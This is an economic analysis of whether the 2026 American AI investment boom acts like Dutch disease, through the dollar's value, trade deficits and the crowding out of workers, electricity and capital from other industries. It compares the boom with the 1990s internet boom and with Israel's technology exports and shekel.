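The real dollar index rose by 2% in March 2026, early in the American conflict with Iran. Investors often buy dollars in a crisis, and the United States gains when oil prices rise because it exports more oil than it imports. The index then changed little until the autumn, when the Federal Reserve was raising rates and the economy was growing faster than expected. The dollar rose in November for the third month in a row, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *AI交易剧震，美元奔向两年来最长月度连涨! 避险资金与加息押注同时涌向美元* (2026).

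The figures for November come from a narrower index that currency traders follow. According to Reuters' *Dollar hovers near 20-month high on AI rally, hawkish Fed bets* (2026), it rose by more than 2% that month, to about 104, compared with about 110 at its peak in January 2025. The index covers only six currencies, chiefly the euro, and leaves out those of Mexico and Taiwan, which supply much of America's AI equipment.

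Two sources appear to disagree about the dollar, mostly because they cover different periods. Angeloni wrote on 5 November, in *How the AI Boom Could Trigger a New Dutch Disease* (2026), that the dollar had fallen over the past two years for reasons unrelated to AI. Two weeks later, 财联社's *华尔街多家投行唱多美元* (2026) reported that Barclays, Deutsche Bank and Standard Chartered all expected AI to keep supporting the dollar, which had risen by about 3.1% since the start of the year. Angeloni was comparing the dollar with late 2024, while the banks were looking at 2026. The fall he described had also shrunk by the time he wrote. In July 2026 the nominal index was 3% lower than in October 2024, and in the third quarter the real index was about 2.5% lower. By October, after the dollar had begun to rise, the real index was less than 1% lower.

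A better starting point for judging AI's effect is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2026 the real dollar was 2% below its November 2022 level and 2% above its 2023 average. It was strong throughout this period, and in July the IMF's *External Sector Report* (2026) described it as close to its highest since 2000, but it was already that strong before the AI boom began.

### More imports before more exports

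The AI boom has so far added more to American imports than to exports. Companies import the servers for a new data centre up front, while foreign customers pay to use them over several years.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, estimated the effect on the trade deficit. Customs officials sort American trade into more than 18,000 product categories. Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, had a language model compare each category with descriptions of industries and rate its relevance to building and running AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. The model rated 645 categories as highly relevant. About half of the trade in them is computing hardware, and the rest is mainly electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, notes that the list also includes refined copper, whose import value had risen by 150%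 since 2023. The results were similar when Waugh changed the model's instructions or matched products with industries without the model.

Imports of AI-related products rose by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports rose by 3%. The AI-related share of all goods imports rose from 15% to 23%. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of the AI-related imports.

Waugh then calculated what trade would have looked like in 2025 if AI-related imports and exports had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023. Without the boom, Waugh estimates, the goods deficit of about $1.2 trillion would have been $194 billion, or 16%, smaller. *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market* (Bove, 2026) reports $265 billion of AI-related imports and $71 billion of exports. These are almost certainly the increases that came with the boom, not the totals, because the difference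 between them is exactly Waugh's $194 billion.

The study covers only goods, so it leaves out exports of AI services, such as a German insurer's subscription to Claude. But AI services exports of $36 billion a year would offset less than a fifth of the $194 billion.

Some of the increase in imports also reflects higher prices. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* notes that Waugh does not separate prices from volumes. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that terms of trade have worsened in countries with more digital infrastructure for AI, partly because the equipment has become more expensive. The United States is paying these higher prices as it builds data centres, unlike a gas exporter in a boom, which receives them.

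Tariffs may make AI's effect on the deficit look larger than it was. At the end of 2025, AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 4.5%, against 12.1% for other goods, because 69% of them were on at least one exemption list. Waugh's calculation uses the growth of other imports as its benchmark, and that growth was slow partly because of the tariffs. The distortion is probably modest, since AI-related imports had already outpaced other imports in early 2024, a year before the new tariffs.

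The overall trade deficit has changed much less than one might expect from Waugh's figures. TD Economics found that it had stayed near $80 billion a month since 2023, because exports of oil and gold rose along with imports of AI equipment. The IMF records a slightly smaller current account deficit in 2025, although *The World Economy's Resilience Rests on Borrowed Money* (Bini Smaghi, 2026) cites a forecast that it will reach 4% of GDP in 2026. AI seems mainly to have kept the deficit from shrinking, rather than to have enlarged it. Americans might not have spent less overall without the boom, because lower interest rates might have led them to build more houses and import more of other things.

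### Foreign money for AI shares

When a Norwegian pension fund buys Microsoft shares, it first has to exchange kroner for dollars. That can strengthen the dollar years before Microsoft earns much from AI abroad. Buying servers from Taiwan doesn't strengthen the dollar, because the buyer has to pay a foreign supplier.

The money can also squeeze other exporters, depending on how people spend it. If foreigners buy 5 of shares in the economy of 100, and the sellers spend the money the way the export windfall was spent, manufacturing output again falls by 3. This time, though, the country has given up a claim on future profits instead of earning the 5. If all 5 pays for imported servers, demand for restaurant meals doesn't rise and manufacturing stays at 30. AI companies spend much of the money they raise on imported equipment, so the squeeze is smaller than the size of the inflow suggests.

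MUFG's *How AI Is Reshaping FX Markets*, a mid-2026 analysis by a Japanese bank, puts net foreign purchases of American shares at $904 billion in the twelve months to May. Private investors bought $781 billion of that. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI firms made up 40% of the value of the American stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022. If foreigners bought shares in proportion to market value, they put about $360 billion into AI firms, ten times what AI services earned abroad. AI firms also raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2023, and some of the buyers were foreign.

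Asian exporters' surpluses are flowing back into American technology shares, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *AI, Europa di coccio tra USA e Asia* (Seminerio, 2026). Part of this money had left the United States to pay for chips. In the early 2000s, such surpluses mostly went into American government bonds.

Yet the real dollar fell by 2% during the twelve months in which foreigners bought those $904 billion of shares. Some buyers probably sold dollars in advance to protect themselves against a fall, which cancels the effect of their purchases on the currency. Importers also sold dollars to pay for equipment, and foreign governments and central banks sold a net $34 billion of long-term American government debt. The inflow may have prevented a larger fall.

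News about AI can still move the dollar within hours. On 23 November 2026 Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the company's market value rose by about $950 billion. The dollar's index against six currencies rose from 103.91 that morning (Reuters, *Dollar steadies as traders take breather from AI wobbles*, 2026) to 104.32 by early the next day in Asia (Reuters, *Dollar climbs as renewed AI euphoria fuels Fed hike bets*, 2026). But even this 0.4% increase had two possible causes, because traders had also become more confident that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December, which a stock market recovery had made less risky.

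### The financial resource curse

Foreign capital can slow a country's growth as well as shrink its other export industries. Gianluca Benigno, Luca Fornaro and Martin Wolf proposed this theory in *The Global Financial Resource Curse*, first circulated in 2020, to explain why American productivity growth slowed after large sums began to arrive from developing countries in the late 1990s.

In the model, innovation comes from firms that sell on world markets. Foreign lending has the same spending effect as an export boom and draws workers out of tradable industries. Inventions are then worth less because the industries that use them are smaller, so firms do less research. Other countries adopt American technology, so their growth eventually slows too.

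Cheaper credit encourages innovation, which can offset the effect of a smaller manufacturing sector. Suppose an invention earns its owner 1% of manufacturing output a year. When manufacturing in the economy of 100 shrinks from 30 to 27, the invention's yearly income falls from 0.30 to 0.27. If firms discount future income at 10% a year, to cover borrowing costs and the risk that a rival overtakes them, the invention's value falls from 3.0 to 2.7. If foreign money lowers the discount rate to 9%, the value returns to 3.0 and firms have as much reason to innovate as before. Benigno, Fornaro and Wolf conclude that the smaller market can outweigh the cheaper credit, which would explain why growth was weak in a period of low interest rates.

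The AI boom differs from their model in two ways. Much of the foreign money goes to an industry that sells on world markets and does a lot of research, so American innovation as a whole won't necessarily slow. But other exporters may fare worse than in the model. Angeloni argues that borrowing by technology companies has pushed up long-term interest rates. If so, a machine-tool maker may face both a smaller market and higher borrowing costs.

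Direct evidence for the theory is limited. Policy Tensor, in *The Generalized Dutch Disease*, compares American states and finds that where finance, insurance and property have a 10% larger share of output, manufacturing's share is about 5% smaller. But a larger share for one industry leaves less for the others even if no factory closes. Like the comparison of oil counties, this one can't detect harm from a stronger currency.

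### The late 1990s

During the internet boom, the dollar gained roughly 30% in real terms between 1995 and early 2002 because investors expected profits that companies had not yet earned. Foreigners bought about $175 billion of American shares, net of sales, in 2000, or 1.7% of GDP, compared with $904 billion, or about 3% of GDP, in the year to May 2026. The current account deficit also widened, to about 4% of GDP in 2000. This period was one of the two strong-dollar periods in which Campbell found lasting losses in the manufacturing industries most exposed to trade.

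The dollar stayed strong for almost two years after the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, peaked in March 2000, even though the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. It then weakened for most of a decade. Between January 2006 and July 2011, the dollar's real index fell from 100 to 84. American internet companies built up much of their foreign business in those years. Other exporters had therefore faced the strongest dollar before the internet companies' foreign income arrived, whereas in the basic Dutch disease model the income comes first.

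Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech*, compare the dotcom crash with the fall in share prices between 6 October and 20 November 2026. The dotcom crash wiped out $5 trillion, or 47.5% of GDP, over 31 months. In the 2026 fall, Nasdaq companies lost $8.7 trillion, or 26.5% of GDP. The dollar also rose during those weeks, so a longer slump in AI shares might not quickly help other exporters.

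The AI boom has not lifted the dollar the way the internet boom did. One reason may be that the dollar was weak in 1995 but already strong in 2022.

### Telling the causes apart

The dollar's role as the world's main reserve currency makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. Hubbard (2026), a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argues that this role makes the dollar stronger and the US current account deficit larger than they would otherwise be. Because of this role, bad news about AI can also strengthen the dollar. When AI shares slumped in mid-November, frightened investors bought dollars for safety. AI might also add to the reserve role. According to a July article for Project Syndicate (2026), computing is becoming an essential input that the whole world pays for in dollars, and sellers then invest the money in dollar assets.

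Interest rates probably explain more of the dollar's rise in the autumn of 2026 than AI shares do. In mid-2026 MUFG expected the Federal Reserve to leave rates unchanged that year and eventually lower them, so it forecast a weaker dollar for 2027. It warned that the dollar would be stronger if the Federal Reserve tightened instead. Foreigners were already buying record amounts of American shares in mid-2026, whereas monetary policy changed between then and the autumn.

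AI is partly responsible for the higher rates. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has called demand from AI his main worry about inflation. But MUFG calculates that computers and similar equipment directly contributed 0.18 percentage points of May's 3.4% underlying inflation rate, or about a twentieth of it. The contribution would be larger if it included construction wages, electricity, and spending by people whose shares have gone up.

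Tariffs affect both the currency and trade. They reduce imports, and foreign retaliation can reduce American exports, so a fall in soybean sales to China would not be evidence of Dutch disease. According to the IMF, past trade barriers have had no clear effect on overall current account balances.

A fall in other exports would not identify the cause either, because a strong dollar hurts a machinery exporter regardless of why it is strong. The following signs would be more informative:

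| | If AI export income lifts the dollar | If foreign purchases of AI shares do | If higher interest rates do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from AI customers abroad | Large and rising | Can be small | Can be small |
| Current account | Steady or improving | Worsening | Could go either way |
| Dollar when AI shares fall | Holds up if customers keep paying | Falls | Falls if traders expect lower rates |

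In late 2026, income from AI customers abroad was still small, even including profits earned through foreign subsidiaries, and forecasters expected the current account deficit to grow. Share purchases and interest rates therefore probably explain the dollar's value better than AI exports do. The dollar held up when AI shares fell in November, but demand for a safe currency explains that better than $36 billion of AI sales does.

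Even if AI exports are strengthening the dollar, the effect may be undetectable for years, because the real dollar often moves by 1% in a month for other reasons. By the calculation used earlier for oil discoveries, foreign earnings from AI would have to reach between $0.8 trillion and $2.1 trillion a year to raise the real dollar by 5%.

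## Is AI drawing workers, power and capital from other American industries?

An AI boom can hurt a factory even if the dollar doesn't move. The factory may lose an electrician to a data centre, pay more for power, or borrow at a higher rate. Torsten Slok used the term "Dutch disease" in this sense in October 2026, when he argued in Apollo's *AI’s Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed* that AI was draining capital, power and labour from industries such as housing and cars. Higher interest rates hurt those industries but have done little to slow AI spending, according to Stocktwits' *AI Boom Is Triggering ‘Dutch Disease’ In The US Economy*.

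By late 2026 the effect was visible in construction and borrowing costs, and to some extent in electricity prices. There was little sign of it in the labour market.

### Workers

AI companies employ few people. A dozen companies the size of Anthropic would employ about 64,000, equal to about 4% of the 1.7 million software developers the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2024. But they pay far more than other employers can. Anthropic's employees received shares worth about $415,000 per person in six months, while the median software developer earned about $133,000 in all of 2024. A machinery maker that needs a machine learning specialist can't match that. Losing a few such specialists would barely shrink its workforce but may limit what it can invent.

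Building data centres takes many more workers. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) assumes that about three-quarters of this extra spending paid for imports, mostly servers. The remaining quarter is about 0.3% of GDP. If it supports as many jobs per dollar as the rest of the economy, it employs about half a million Americans, or 0.3% of all workers. By comparison, factories in the economy of 100 lost 3% of the country's workers.

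Many of the half million would otherwise be working on other buildings, and some would have no job. In Furman's simulation, which uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, the build-out lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or about 170,000 people.

The pull is stronger in the building trades. Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle found that data centres were drawing workers and equipment away from other building projects, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. They attribute this to gross margins that are more than twice as high on data centre construction as on non-tech projects. A contractor can therefore offer an electrician a raise to wire a data centre and still earn more than on a factory.

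A general shortage of labour would make wages rise faster. In October most Federal Reserve officials judged that wage growth was consistent with 2% inflation, according to *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Since inflation was well above 2%, Paul Donovan of the bank UBS infers that wages are falling behind prices. In Corden and Neary's model, by contrast, factories shrink because wages rise faster than the price of the factories' goods. Electricians could still be getting large raises with little effect on the average, since they make up only about one in 200 American workers and earned a median of about $62,000 in 2024.

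AI could also make workers easier to find. The United States has about 18 million office and administrative workers, so if AI displaced 3% of them, it would free as many people as the build-out employs. But a claims clerk can't retrain in a month to replace an electrician a factory has lost, so factories would benefit only slowly, as people retrained or chose a trade over an office job.

AI could also make credit cheaper if it replaces workers. *From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares two possible effects of the same investment in computers and software. If the equipment makes workers more useful, output and inflation rise and the central bank needs higher interest rates, but it can keep rates lower if the equipment replaces workers.

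Neither benefit was visible in 2026. According to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), unemployment was steady, and a study of 21,000 American firms linked AI adoption to more hiring. Slok (*The Daily Spark*, 2026) thinks AI creates far more jobs than it displaces. If so, AI is making labour scarcer, which would strengthen his case for Dutch disease.

### Electricity and chips

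AI developers can outbid most other users for power because electricity is a small part of their costs. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts around the clock and costs $600 million a year in equipment and buildings. If electricity goes up by $20 per megawatt-hour, its yearly costs rise by about $18 million, or 3%. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours to make a tonne of metal, so the same increase adds $280 to the cost of a tonne, or 9% of its price if aluminium sells for $3,000 a tonne.

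Smelters were in trouble before the AI boom. Century Aluminum idled its plant at Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 because power had become too expensive, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI can still make such a plant harder to reopen, because the owner may earn more by selling the site and its grid connection to a data centre developer.

Steelmakers also blame data centres for their higher electricity costs, Horwich reports, although data centre construction has raised the price of the steel they sell. Federal Reserve officials said in June 2026 that demand for AI infrastructure was keeping upward pressure on electricity prices, according to the research firm MacroMicro. Ma (2025) reported in *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* that bills had already risen substantially in parts of the Midwest and South-east, where developers have land for very large data centres.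 Many American factories are in the same regions.

This doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused, because utilities were also replacing old equipment and the conflict with Iran had raised energy prices. The effect on most exporters is small in any case. American manufacturers as a whole spend only about 1% of their revenue on electricity, so even a 20% increase in electricity prices would raise their costs by about 0.2% of revenue. A factory that wants to expand may suffer more from waiting for a grid connection.

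Data centres have also made memory chips scarce, which has raised costs for makers of cars and personal computers. *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (Sen, 2026) quotes a speech in which John Williams of the New York Fed described a race between supply and demand for such goods and said that "so far, demand is winning". But chips trade on a world market, so a carmaker in Germany also pays more for them and gains little advantage over one in Michigan. Power, however, is mostly local, so foreign competitors don't share the cost when electricity prices rise in Ohio.

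### Capital

Angeloni thinks technology companies' borrowing has raised interest rates, and he blames most of the damage on those higher rates. He cites Oxford Economics data showing investment growing strongly in information technology but stagnant or falling in other industries.

Furman's figures show the same split. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026, a difference of roughly $235 billion a year at today's GDP. Adjusted for construction costs, spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year, and spending on offices and warehouses fell by 13% each. Construction of power facilities, including oil and gas, rose by 6%, probably in part to serve data centres.

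Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, attributes this to crowding out. When an economy has few idle workers and one group wants to borrow much more, interest rates rise until others invest less. Interest is a small part of the cost of chips because they wear out or become obsolete quickly, so AI companies aren't the ones that cut back. Suppose a company repays a loan in equal yearly instalments over the life of what it bought. A rise in the interest rate from 5% to 6% then increases each instalment by 3% for a server that lasts five years, and by 14% for a factory building that lasts forty.

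Other investment rose during the internet boom of the 1990s. Krugman attributes this mainly to foreign capital, which paid for much of that boom, and he sees no similar surge now. His view is consistent with the current account deficit, which has to equal a country's net inflow of capital and had not grown much by May 2026. Foreigners bought a record $904 billion of American shares in the year to that month, but other flows, such as American purchases of foreign assets, must have offset those purchases.

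With a larger net inflow of foreign money, interest rates would have risen less and home builders would have suffered less. But the trade deficit would have grown, probably with a stronger dollar, and exporters would have lost more. Unless Americans save more, an investment boom must reduce other investment or worsen the trade balance.

Part of the fall in construction has other causes. Government subsidies for chip and battery plants had pushed factory building to a record in 2024, and it was likely to fall as companies finished those plants. Many offices were half empty because people worked from home, and mortgage rates had been high since 2022, before the boom. Horwich notes that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Crowding out could explain this, but housing may also have weakened for unrelated reasons and left room for data centres.

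The BIS found less sign of crowding out when it compared countries. Those that scored higher on an index of AI preparedness had faster growth in business investment and higher total investment, so the growth did not seem to come at the expense of housing or public projects. But these countries may invest more for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing countries would not reveal the harm if AI raised interest rates everywhere.

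### The Goldman Sachs estimate

In August 2026 Rindels and Mericle put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of GDP. They estimated that the surge in AI companies' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which had reduced other investment by perhaps $10 billion. They concluded that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the harm to other industries.

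An estimate of this kind depends on how much the extra bonds raise interest rates and how much investment companies cancel as a result. The rise in rates was small, at 0.05 percentage points. A company that borrows $100 million would pay another $50,000 a year, which is rarely enough to stop a project. Together, the two results imply that a rise of a full percentage point would reduce other investment by about $200 billion, or 4%.

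The $10 billion covers only the effect of borrowing. Rindels and Mericle treated two other effects separately. Companies cut other technology spending to pay for AI, which mostly moves money from one supplier to another, and data centres take construction workers and equipment from other projects. The $10 billion probably also leaves out any increase in the Federal Reserve's own interest rate that AI made necessary.

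Interest rates rose further after the study. In September the Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4%, and the yield on ten-year government bonds reached 5%, up from about 4.2% at the start of the year. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that borrowing by the largest cloud companies partly explained the rise in yields. The five biggest issued $121 billion of American bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024 (Roytburg 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing worldwide to reach almost $570 billion in 2026.

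Others blame AI less. The bond investor PIMCO attributes most of the rise to the conflict in Iran and to expectations that Warsh would raise rates. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Sebastian Mallaby points instead to inflation, uncertain policy and the federal deficit of almost $2 trillion a year. That deficit is more than three times what Morgan Stanley expects AI companies to borrow worldwide.

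The cause of higher borrowing costs may also depend on the length of the loan. Slok (2026) argues in *AI and Financial Stability* that bonds from AI companies mainly raise the cost of two- to seven-year loans, while the federal deficit mainly affects loans of twenty to thirty years. A manufacturer that borrows for five years to buy machines would then compete with AI companies for credit more directly than the government does when it sells a thirty-year bond.

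The table applies Goldman's implied ratio to the 0.8-point rise in the ten-year yield, assuming that companies' borrowing costs rose by the same amount.

| Share of the rise due to AI | Increase in borrowing costs | Other investment lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's estimate | 0.05 points | $10 billion |
| A quarter | 0.2 points | $40 billion |
| Half | 0.4 points | $80 billion |
| All | 0.8 points | $160 billion |

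Even if AI had caused the whole increase in borrowing costs, that increase would explain only about two-thirds of the $235 billion fall in other investment. The ratio may be too low for housing, which responds more strongly to interest rates than most business investment does.

Furman's simulation provides a rough check on the table. In it, the AI build-out and the accompanying rise in share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6%, in an economy that already had full employment and too much inflation. A common rule of thumb is that a central bank should raise its rate by half a point to a full point for every 1% of excess demand. By that rule, AI would be responsible for about 0.3 to 0.6 points, or one or two ordinary rate rises. Long-term rates usually move less than the central bank's rate, so the second and third rows of the table are more plausible than the first or last.

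Angeloni disputes one step in this reasoning because he thinks AI's gains go to too few people to do much for demand. But about half of the 0.6% in Furman's simulation comes from the stock market. Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed estimates that Americans spend about 3 cents of each additional dollar of stock wealth, which would add between 0.5% and 1% of GDP to consumption each year. Stock ownership is concentrated, but this extra spending is still large enough to affect inflation and interest rates.

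Slok points out that many companies and homeowners fixed their borrowing at low rates during the pandemic, so the government has borne most of the additional cost of higher rates. A manufacturer that did so is protected on its old loans, but it would have to pay around 6% on a new one even with a good credit rating. Existing factories can therefore keep running while fewer companies build new ones, and the loss of exports would appear only years later.

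### Dutch disease or crowding out?

AI's effect on other American industries up to late 2026 was mostly ordinary crowding out. Dutch disease starts with a surge of income from abroad, but AI services earn only about $36 billion a year from foreigners. That is about 4% of the $840 billion a year that Furman estimates is spent on data centres, computers and communications equipment. Profits, borrowing and share sales paid for nearly all the rest of that spending.

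The industries losing out also differ from those in a typical export boom, which normally draws workers into non-traded industries such as construction and squeezes companies that sell on world markets. In 2026, the main losers included housing, offices and warehouses, which are all non-traded. Carmakers do compete with foreign producers, but Stocktwits reports that Slok listed them because their customers buy on credit. Ehsan (2026) quotes Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, in its headline: *Fed's Goolsbee Says AI Data Centers Look Like 'Old-Fashioned Overheating'*. A boom in office towers or railways could have had much the same effect.

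Part of the build-out belongs to an export boom, because some data centres will serve customers abroad. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from abroad. If the same share of the new computing capacity serves foreign customers, then a third of the half million workers, or about 0.1% of American workers, count towards the resource movement effect.

Crowding out can still do lasting harm to exporters. If high interest rates stop a machine-tool maker from replacing its equipment for several years, it may permanently lose customers. Higher rates can also discourage research. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites work by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto, who showed that interest rates affect how much firms spend on developing and adopting technology, and therefore their later productivity.

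The pressure may last a long time by the standards of investment booms. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist who studies how companies finance data centres, projects that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasts of the five largest cloud companies' spending in 2027 more than doubled in the year to October 2026, from $495 billion to $1.13 trillion. Voters could slow the build-out, since in November 44 places passed measures restricting data centres.

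When construction slows, electricians and builders will become available again, and AI companies will need to borrow less. But the data centres will still need electricity, so factories may have to compete with them for power long after competition for workers and capital has eased.

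## What do Israel's technology exports and Britain's finance show?

Israel is the closest existing example of a services export boom. It sold about $92 billion of services abroad in 2025, or 56% of all its exports, according to Ynet's *Israeli exports hit all-time record of $165 billion in 2025*. Most of this was software and other technology work. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength with Increase in GDP* (2026) instead counts high-tech exports, which include hardware such as chips and exclude services such as tourism, and puts them at $85 billion. The high-tech industry produced 18.3% of GDP with 11.4% of the country's workers.

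Israel's technology exports are about 14% of its GDP, while American sales of AI services abroad are about 0.12% of American GDP. Israel's technology industry also employs far more people relative to its sales, exporting about $210,000 per worker, roughly a sixtieth of Anthropic's revenue per employee. Much of the Israeli income pays salaries at foreign companies' research centres there, so less of it is rent. Israel is therefore a better guide to how a services boom competes for workers than to how a country spends a windfall.

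### What moved the shekel

The dollar fell from an average of about 3.7 shekels in April 2025 to about 3.1 in April 2026, according to Ynet's *Israel’s economy flooded with dollars, raising fears for exports, jobs and growth*. In June it fell to 2.8, its lowest since 1993. It then rose to a 14-month high of 3.38 shekels on 25 November, according to Globes' *Shekel slides to 14-month weakest against dollar* (2026). On 1 December it dropped sharply again (NEWSru.co.il's *Курсы валют в Израиле на 1 декабря 2026 года* (2026)).

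The dollar rate exaggerates the shekel's rise, because the dollar was weak everywhere in 2025. That year the shekel rose by 11% against the dollar, 8% against the currencies of Israel's trading partners and only 1% against the euro, according to *Inflation and Monetary Policy*, a chapter of the Bank of Israel's annual report. Much of the rise also reversed an earlier fall. Another chapter, *Growth and Aggregate Activity*, reports that the real exchange rate weakened by 9.2% in 2023, when Israelis were protesting against changes to the courts and the war in Gaza began. It recovered by 0.5% in 2024 and 5.6% in 2025. The shekel's average real value in 2025 was still about 2.5% below that of 2022.

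Technology income better explains the shekel's rise before the war. From 2009 to 2022 the shekel gained about 1.7% a year in real terms, or 27% in all, and the current account surplus averaged 2.7% of GDP. The Bank of Israel links the long rise to these surpluses and to rising productivity relative to other countries, and technology exports contributed to both. Natural gas contributed too, mainly by replacing imported fuel. Gas exports to Egypt and Jordan earn only around $3 billion a year, about 2% of total exports, so they can't explain a sudden jump in 2025.

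Technology exports can't easily explain that jump either. Israel's exports shrank by 3.7% in 2024 and grew by 5.9% in 2025, close to their average rate before the war. They surged only at the end of 2025, a year after the shekel had begun to climb, and the Bank of Israel found that the surge came largely from what several Israeli companies produced abroad. The current account surplus shrank from $15.8 billion to $8.9 billion in 2025, and Yannay Spitzer, an economist who taught at the Hebrew University, argues in Calcalist's *The strong shekel is becoming Israel’s next economic crisis* that exports therefore can't be the cause. But a shrinking surplus doesn't rule out Dutch disease, because in the economy of 100, people spend the whole windfall and the trade balance never improves.

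War risk explains more of the shekel's rise. Economists at the Bank of Israel used weekly data from 2016 to 2020 to estimate how the shekel normally responds to American share prices, American interest rates, the euro-dollar exchange rate and expected volatility in share prices. They then predicted the shekel's path from 2021. Just before Israel's offensive in Lebanon in late 2024, the shekel was about 20% weaker than predicted. By the end of 2025 the gap had nearly closed, and the cost of insuring Israeli government debt against default had fallen. The Bank also kept its interest rate at 4.5% until November 2025 as the risk receded, which made shekel deposits more attractive. The method would miss a slow gain from exports, though, because it would treat that gain as part of the long-run trend.

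Pension funds and insurers were the other large influence on the shekel. Suppose an Israeli fund owns $100 million of American shares and wants only half of that exposed to the dollar, so it has sold $50 million in advance. If the shares rise by 10%, the fund has $60 million exposed but wants $55 million, so it sells another $5 million for shekels. If the shares fall by 10%, it has to buy $5 million back. In the second half of 2025 these institutions sold more than $23 billion, or 3.5% of Israel's GDP, according to Globes' *Institutions' hedging changes lie behind shekel's strength*. That was more than twice the current account surplus for the whole year.

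The clearest data on who was buying shekels come from the second quarter of 2026, when the shekel rose 5.9% against the dollar even though the dollar was gaining on most major currencies. The Bank of Israel's *Israel’s foreign currency market in the second quarter of 2026* (2026) shows that institutions sold a net $18.3 billion of foreign currency, while businesses bought a net $12.2 billion. If export earnings had been driving the shekel's rise, businesses should have been selling dollars. The business figure isn't conclusive, because it combines exporters with importers, who always need dollars.

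Technology did bring in dollars through the sale of companies. The bank UBS attributed the shekel's rally to hedging and a large payment by Google, according to Ynet's *Shekel shocker may force Bank of Israel to act*. Google had agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, an Israeli cybersecurity firm, for $32 billion. Founders and employees convert part of such a sum into shekels to pay taxes and to spend, but the part that goes to foreign venture funds never becomes shekels. Like foreign purchases of American AI shares, such a sale can raise the currency's value without any export income.

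America's AI boom therefore helped strengthen the shekel even though Israel sells few AI models. AI firms make up so much of the American stock market that each rise in their shares gave Israeli funds a reason to sell dollars. Calcalist cites some estimates that American share prices and the hedging that follows them account for 30% to 40% of the shekel's rise.

The process then reversed. When American shares fell in the autumn of 2026, the funds had a record $113.6 billion of hedges and had to buy dollars, according to Globes' *Shekel depreciation continues amid global market selloff* (2026). The shekel lost about 12% in less than a month. Israel's election in late October had produced no government, traders feared more fighting with Iran, and American interest rates were above Israeli ones. Together, these factors probably mattered more than technology exports, which are unlikely to have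 changed much in a month.

### Did other exporters shrink?

One sign of Dutch disease did appear in 2025, when prices rose by 3.4% for non-tradable goods and services but only 1.4% for tradable ones. But the war would have had this effect even without an export boom. Reserve duty kept an average of about 30,000 people from their jobs, and the government had barred almost all Palestinian workers, who had made up about 30% of the construction workforce. The Bank of Israel estimates that the labour shortage added more than 0.9 percentage points to inflation.

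Israel's manufacturing sector as a whole grew. It employed about 408,000 people in the second quarter of 2025 and 429,000 a year later, according to *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Output rose by 8.3% in 2025 after a slight fall in 2024, according to FRED's *Production* (2026). The monthly series is volatile, but in July 2026 output was 18.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Central Bureau of Statistics data in Trading Economics' *Israel Manufacturing Production*.

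These totals are a poor measure of the lagging sector because they include factories that were also booming. The Israel Innovation Authority reports that high-tech hardware output rose by NIS 16 billion (new Israeli shekels), or 20.7%, in 2025, and suggests that demand for AI chips and computing may explain part of the rise. If manufacturing makes up about a tenth of Israel's GDP, its 8.3% growth was worth roughly NIS 17 billion. Hardware would then account for nearly all of that growth, and output from other factories would have barely grown on average. This comparison is only rough because it mixes two kinds of statistics.

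Weapons makers also did well. Defence exports doubled from $7.2 billion in 2019 to $14.8 billion in 2024, and foreign sales by the three largest defence exporters rose 15.6% in 2025. Some other manufacturers did badly, but not always because of the shekel. Drug makers' output, for example, fell more than 10%, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *In 2025, High-Tech Output Grew in Real Terms By 8.2%*.

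Exporters also lost some sales because of politics. The Bank of Israel compared sales of Israeli civilian goods, excluding chips and diamonds, in two groups of EU countries. Sales to Sweden and the countries that had recently recognised a Palestinian state fell from $4.7 billion in 2023 to $4.2 billion in 2025. Sales to the rest rose from $8.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Most countries in both groups use the euro, so the exchange rate can't explain much of the difference.

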